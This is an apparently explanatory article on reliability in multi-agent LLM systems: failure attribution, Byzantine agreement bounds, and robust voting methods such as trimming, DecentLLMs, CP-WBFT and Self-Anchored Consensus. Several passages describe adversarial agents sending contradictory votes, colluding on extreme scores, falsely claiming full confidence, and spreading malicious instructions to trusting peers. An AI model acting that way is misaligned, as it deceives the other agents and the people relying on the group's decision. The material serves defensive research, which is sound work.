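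The auditor also used fewer tokens, at 973 per problem compared with 1,762 for the judge and 2,046 for solving the problem again. However, the gain shrinks as the agents improve. On GSM8K, it was 3.7 points for debating teams built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but 0.4 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which already scored 93.6% by voting. The method also works only if at least one branch is right. If every agent wrongly assumes that customer numbers are integers, the tree does not split at that point and the auditor has no branches to compare.

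### Which agent erred, and when

After a failed run, someone has to decide what to repair. Researchers call finding the responsible agent and the decisive step "failure attribution". If Builder A's type definition caused the failure, rewriting the integrator's instructions will not help. The step matters too, because if the system goes back to a point after the error, the false statement is still in the record and the run will probably fail again. Going back too far removes the error but wastes work.

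The Who&When dataset, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in 2025 with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tests whether a program can identify the agent responsible for a failure and the decisive step. According to Pitre and colleagues, it covers 127 systems and has 184 annotations identifying both. A method can score well on the agent and badly on the step, because a team has a handful of agents but a run may have hundreds of steps. Knowing the agent is enough to improve its instructions before the next run, but resuming the failed run requires knowing the step.

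One way to confirm that a suspected step caused a failure is to correct it and rerun the steps that follow. A single success is weak evidence, because agents vary from run to run and the team might have succeeded anyway. If uncorrected reruns succeed 30% of the time, a corrected rerun has the same 30% chance even when the correction makes no difference. The test therefore needs several reruns with the correction and several without.

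There may also be no single agent at fault, since Builder B or the integrator could have caught Builder A's wrong definition. Automatic labels have the same ambiguity. Pitre and colleagues had a language model mark early agreement in the same debates twice, using nearly identical definitions. The two sets of labels matched on whether it occurred in 81% of debates. Where both sets marked it, they placed its start in the same round 81% of the time. These figures measure consistency, and accuracy could be lower. Debates of a few rounds are also much easier to label than long runs with files and tools.

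A single judge may struggle with a long trace. *POIROT* (2026) instead divides the judging among the agents of the system under investigation. These agents know their own parts of the task, but one that found an error convincing during the run may well do so again afterwards. Xie and colleagues' record of where each claim came from would make it easier to attribute errors.

### When a check is worth having

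A check by another agent is most promising when checking is easier than doing the work. Finding a route through a maze can take a long search, but anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it crosses a wall. By contrast, checking that a summary of 100 reports leaves out nothing important takes about as much reading as writing it did.

AgentAuditor's results suggest that comparing two lines of reasoning can be easier than producing one. On GSM8K problems that only a minority of the agents had solved, it was right nearly twice as often as a model that started from scratch. Its special training may account for part of that difference.

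When checking is no easier than the work, having a second agent do the task separately takes about as much effort as a careful review, and the first agent's argument can't sway the second because the second hasn't read it. A reviewer can get some of the same protection by working out its own answer before reading the worker's. Similarly, Sun and colleagues' pairs of agents did better on puzzles when they recomputed each other's answers.

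Access to evidence seems to matter more than the number of agents. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, Pitre and colleagues found that letting teams retrieve documents reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference. Because the whole team could use retrieval, this does not isolate the effect of giving documents to a checker. But it fits the reviewer's arithmetic, in which the errors that get through are mostly those that both worker and reviewer tend to accept.

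## Agreement among agents when some are faulty

In the votes described so far, ordinary software collected and counted the answers. A company that runs all the agents can usually arrange this. But if the two builders and the integrator belong to separate companies, there may be no program that all three companies trust. The agents then have to send their votes to one another and each do their own count, and these counts can differ.

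Suppose Builder A votes for a full rebuild, Builder B votes for a patch, and the integrator is faulty. The integrator sends Builder A a vote for a rebuild and Builder B a vote for a patch. Each builder counts two votes to one for its own choice and goes ahead.

### Three ways to be faulty

The number of agents a group needs depends on what a faulty agent can do. In the table, *B* is the number of faulty agents the group must tolerate.

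| Fault | What the other agents receive | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | Nothing | 2*B* + 1 |
| The agent gives everyone the same wrong value | The same wrong value | 2*B* + 1 |
| The agent is Byzantine, meaning that it may do anything at all | Anything, including different values for different agents | 3*B* + 1 |

If some agents may stop, the others can act once a majority has responded. Any two majorities share a member, so two parts of the group can't make conflicting decisions. If *B* faulty agents each send everyone the same wrong value, all the agents count the same votes, and the majority is right as long as the other *B* + 1 are.

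*The Six Sigma Agent* uses 2*B* + 1 agents because it treats a model's errors as crashes. The number is right for a majority vote, but the comparison is misleading because a crashed agent sends nothing, while a working agent can send a wrong value. Algorithms designed only for crashes will accept that value as if it were right.

A language-model agent can send contradictory messages without intending to deceive. If two peers ask for its answer, the model writes each a separate reply, and the two may not match. The harness can prevent this by storing one reply and sending it to everyone. A shared chat room has a similar effect, since all the agents read the same messages.

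### Why three agents are not enough

The word "Byzantine" comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). In their story, generals camped around a city must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. With unsigned messages, a group of *N* agents can tolerate *B* Byzantine ones only if

*N* ≥ 3*B* + 1

The smallest case in which agreement fails is three agents with one traitor. Suppose Builder A has to tell Builder B and the integrator whether to rebuild or patch. Honest recipients must follow the same order, and if Builder A is honest, they must follow the order it sent.

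The integrator receives the order "rebuild" from Builder A, while Builder B reports that Builder A told it "patch". If Builder B is lying, the integrator must rebuild, because an honest Builder A ordered it. But Builder A may instead have sent the two agents different orders. The integrator receives the same messages either way, so it has to rebuild in both cases.

Now suppose Builder A is the traitor and did send different orders. Builder B hears "patch" from Builder A and "rebuild" from the integrator. By the same reasoning, it has to patch, while the integrator rebuilds. No other rule can help the two honest agents, because neither can tell who lied.

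Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one are often wrong in this field, and refer readers to a rigorous proof in their earlier paper. The result extends to larger groups. If an algorithm let six agents tolerate two traitors, three agents could run it by each simulating two of the six. One traitor among the three would control only two of the six, so the algorithm would let three agents tolerate one traitor, which is impossible.

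Four agents can tolerate one traitor. The sender gives its value to the other three, each of them passes what it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three values it has received. If one recipient lies, the two honest ones each still have two copies of the sender's value. If the sender lies, all three recipients are honest and end up with the same three values, so they reach the same result. This takes nine messages for each value. Tolerating two traitors takes seven agents, a further round of relaying and 156 messages. Relaying and counting require no judgement, so ordinary code in each agent's harness can do both.

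Signatures make the problem easier. Builder B could not forge an order from Builder A, and if Builder A signed two different orders, the others could compare them and see that Builder A was the traitor. Honest agents can then agree on what a sender said, however many traitors there are. For a majority vote to reflect the honest agents' values, they still have to outnumber the traitors, which takes 2*B* + 1 agents when there are *B* traitors. Lamport gives this number in his note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980). He adds that when the faults are accidental, the signatures only have to withstand random errors, so they take much less computation than signatures that must stop a forger.

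### Agreement is not truth

Computer scientists usually require three properties of such an algorithm:

- Agreement: no two honest agents decide on different values.
- Validity: the decision depends on what the agents started with. In a common version, if all honest agents start with the same value, they must decide on it.
- Termination: every honest agent eventually decides.

Without validity, a group could satisfy the other two properties by always answering 0. But none of the three requires the decision to be true. If all the honest agents start by believing that customer numbers are integers, validity requires them to decide that they are, even if they are not.

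Lamport and colleagues wanted to keep traitors from causing a "bad plan", but did not try to define one. They reasoned that a few traitors can change a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice is bad. This may be reasonable for attacking or retreating, but it doesn't work for facts, because an even split over customer numbers does not make both definitions right.

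*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) discusses a stricter version of validity, which accepts only values that pass a test. This works when every agent can run the same program and get the same result. When the question needs a language model's judgement, the agents' opinions have to replace the test, and those opinions can all be wrong.

The three properties also do not ensure that agents act on what they decided. In the coordination game of *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), some faulty agents always announce one move to everyone and then make another.

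### Settling on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language-model agents can reach agreement without being given an algorithm. Each agent started with a random whole number between 0 and 50 and had no reason to prefer one number over another. In each round, the agents proposed numbers with short justifications, read one another's proposals and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

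With no faulty agents, 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Mentioning that traitors might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1% and doubled the time it took to agree.

The same task is trivial for conventional programs. After one exchange, every agent has the same list of numbers, so a rule such as "take the smallest" produces agreement immediately. The LLM agents had no such rule and had to find one that they would all follow.

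Berdoz and colleagues then put one to four Byzantine agents in a group with eight honest copies of Qwen3-14B. They report that even one Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse. Most failed runs timed out, and honest agents rarely settled on an invalid number.

The wording of the prompt may explain part of the collapse. The version that warned about traitors told honest agents that all agents had to propose the same number to win, although it later mentioned only the honest ones. A traitor has no reason to propose the same number, so an agent that took the first statement literally might never vote to stop.

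The Byzantine agents in this game had to send everyone the same message, so they were weaker than Lamport's traitors, but the definition of success was stricter than usual. No algorithm could guarantee success by this definition, even against a single traitor. If nine agents all propose different numbers, any rule has to pick one agent's number, and that agent may be the traitor.

### Trimming the extremes

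Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. They used 15 honest agents, so *N* ≥ 3*B* + 1 holds for up to seven Byzantine ones. The agents often failed to reach agreement well within that limit. In one set of tests, with ten runs for each number of faulty agents, they agreed in 60% of runs with no Byzantine agents, 30% with two and 20% with four. More rounds did not reliably help. These failures are consistent with the theory, which guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists but not that a group of agents will behave as that algorithm would.

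Anand and Pappas then had ordinary software trim the list of proposals before each agent read it. If at most *B* agents are Byzantine, the software removes the *B* highest and the *B* lowest numbers. The remaining numbers all fall within the range of the honest ones, because any number outside that range comes from a Byzantine agent, and there are at most *B* of those.

Suppose three honest agents hold 20, 22 and 25, and a traitor sends 50 to the first and 0 to the second. Each agent drops the highest and lowest of its four numbers and averages the other two. The first agent averages 22 and 25 to get 23.5, and the second averages 20 and 22 to get 21. Whatever the traitor sends the third agent, its average also falls between 21 and 23.5. The honest numbers were up to 5 apart and are now at most 2.5 apart, and each further round at least halves the gap.

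In the experiment, the model chose its next number from the trimmed list instead of averaging the list. The groups now agreed in all ten runs with zero, two and four Byzantine agents, even though the software always removed six numbers from each end. A designer therefore may not need to know the exact number of Byzantine agents. Trimming also raised agreement from 60% to 100% when there were no Byzantine agents, so some of its benefit probably comes from giving agents a narrower range to choose from.

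Trimming continued to work beyond the limit of seven Byzantine agents. Anand and Pappas point out that exceeding the limit means only that some adversary can defeat the group. Their adversaries did not know about the trimming and pushed towards the ends of the range, where it removes numbers. An adversary that stayed within the range of the honest agents' numbers could get its own past the trimming. Their adversaries also sent everyone the same number, and the experiment counted any shared number as a success, regardless of who had proposed it.

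Both experiments used models far smaller than those companies now use for serious work. Qwen3-14B succeeded about four times as often as Qwen3-8B, so a much stronger model might succeed easily. Even so, that would be a poor reason to rely on the model for agreement when a few lines of code can handle it.

### Answers that are not numbers

Written answers have no numerical order, so software can't directly discard the highest and lowest. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a system, DecentLLMs, that scores the answers first. Worker agents answer a question separately, and evaluator agents score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria. The evaluators exchange scores through an algorithm that ensures every evaluator receives the same ones. Ordinary code then finds the geometric median of each answer's scores, which is the point with the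 smallest total distance to all of them.

One extreme evaluator has little effect on this point. In one example, eight honest evaluators scored the best answer between 66 and 100 out of 100, and a Byzantine evaluator gave it 0. The average would have been 79, but the combined score was 88.

DecentLLMs assumes that most evaluators are honest, but an honest majority may not be enough. Eight honest evaluators chose the right answer against up to six colluding ones, but chose a wrong answer against seven. This is probably because the colluders all gave the same extreme scores, while the honest evaluators' scores varied.

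Honest evaluators can also be wrong together. In the same example, one wrong answer got a combined score of 83, higher than two of the right answers. The sabotaged answers were easier to spot because they contained advertisements and altered numbers.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes CP-WBFT, a method in which each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties. At that stage, one agent with a confidence of 0.95 outweighs six that support another answer with a confidence of 0.9 each. The confidence comes either from asking the agent or from a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations.

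CP-WBFT reportedly works with six Byzantine agents out of seven, far beyond the classical limit. However, the "Byzantine" agents were only weaker models answering as well as they could, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside GPT-4o mini. Each test used ten questions, chosen because weaker models tend to get them wrong. With the classifier, the group answered all of them correctly. When the agents stated their own confidence, a fully connected group got 90% of the mathematics questions right but only 30% of the safety questions. These results suggest that confidence can sometimes identify the better model, but they don't show that the method withstands agents that deliberately give false answers.

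CP-WBFT assumes that agents report their confidence honestly. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested it with adversaries that gave a weak model's answers and claimed a confidence of 1.0. They compared it with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which agents ignore claimed confidence and score their neighbours' answers themselves. Each agent drops up to *F* of the lowest-scoring answers, provided that they score below its own, and revises its answer after reading the rest. It doesn't drop answers for scoring high, because a high score is not suspicious.

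The table shows the accuracy of the strongest honest agents before and after the exchange, in fully connected groups of seven.

| Questions | Strongest model | Adversaries | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o mini | 1 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 1 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

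The test with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of 2026, shows that a capable model does not protect a group from a bad agreement rule. It also shows that discussion under SAC can do harm. Four of the seven agents were honest, and all four solved every problem before reading anything, so a plain majority vote on first answers would have scored 100%. In the mathematics test with GPT-4o mini, however, SAC raised the accuracy of the two weaker honest agents from 26% to 34%.

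SAC is designed for networks in which no agent has more than *F* Byzantine neighbours. It also requires that, for any two non-overlapping sets of agents, at least one set contains an agent with *F* + 1 or more neighbours outside that set. Each agent then has more than *F* neighbours, so at least one answer remains after it drops *F* of them, and the dropped messages can't split the network into isolated parts. This condition ensures that information can spread, but not that the agents reach the same answer.

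The assumption that agents can recognise a good answer is the most likely to fail. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may give right answers low scores and keep its own wrong one. The adversaries they tested only replayed a weak model's answers, and carefully argued wrong answers would be a harder test.

### When every agent runs the same model

All of these methods depend on a limit to the number of faulty agents. As *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) explains, the classical guarantees need only that limit. The theory lets faulty agents work together, as Lamport's traitors may, so *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) is mistaken when it criticises the theory for assuming that agents fail independently. Correlated errors matter because they make the limit hard to know.

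If every wrong answer counts as a Byzantine fault, ten agents can tolerate three faults. When each agent is wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, four or more agents are wrong on 1.3% of questions. This rises to 4.8% if all ten share one answer on 40% of questions and judge independently on the rest, and to 10% if they always give the same answer.

He and Yu prefer to count such mistakes separately, because an agent that misjudges a question can still follow the protocol. Such an agent doesn't prevent agreement, but it helps the group agree on something wrong. In their example, several agents approve write access for an account that should only be able to read. All the messages are properly signed and arrive on time, and the protocol works as designed.

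Suppose ten agents vote on such requests, up to three are Byzantine, and a request needs *q* approvals. The threshold *q* can be at most 7, because otherwise the three could block every good request by refusing to vote. It must also be at least 7, so that any two sets of approvers share at least four agents. At least one of the shared agents is then honest and will not approve two conflicting requests.

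With *q* = 7, a bad request passes if the three Byzantine agents and four honest ones approve it. If the honest agents are copies of one model, four of them could easily make the same mistake, and so could all seven. Raising *q* to 8 would make this slightly harder but would let the Byzantine agents block every request. He and Yu therefore propose estimating how many honest agents are likely to approve the same bad request, and choosing *q* and the group size based on that estimate.

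A limit on *B* is still meaningful for faults that affect agents separately, such as a crashed machine, a stolen password or one company's dishonest agent. It means much less for a mistake that every copy of a model tends to make, or for malicious text that all the agents read, because text that deceives one copy will probably deceive the others.

The number of faulty agents can also grow during a run. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how one compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to peers that trust it until the whole network is compromised. Errors can spread in the same way, so a group that starts with one mistaken agent may have more than *B* by the time it votes.
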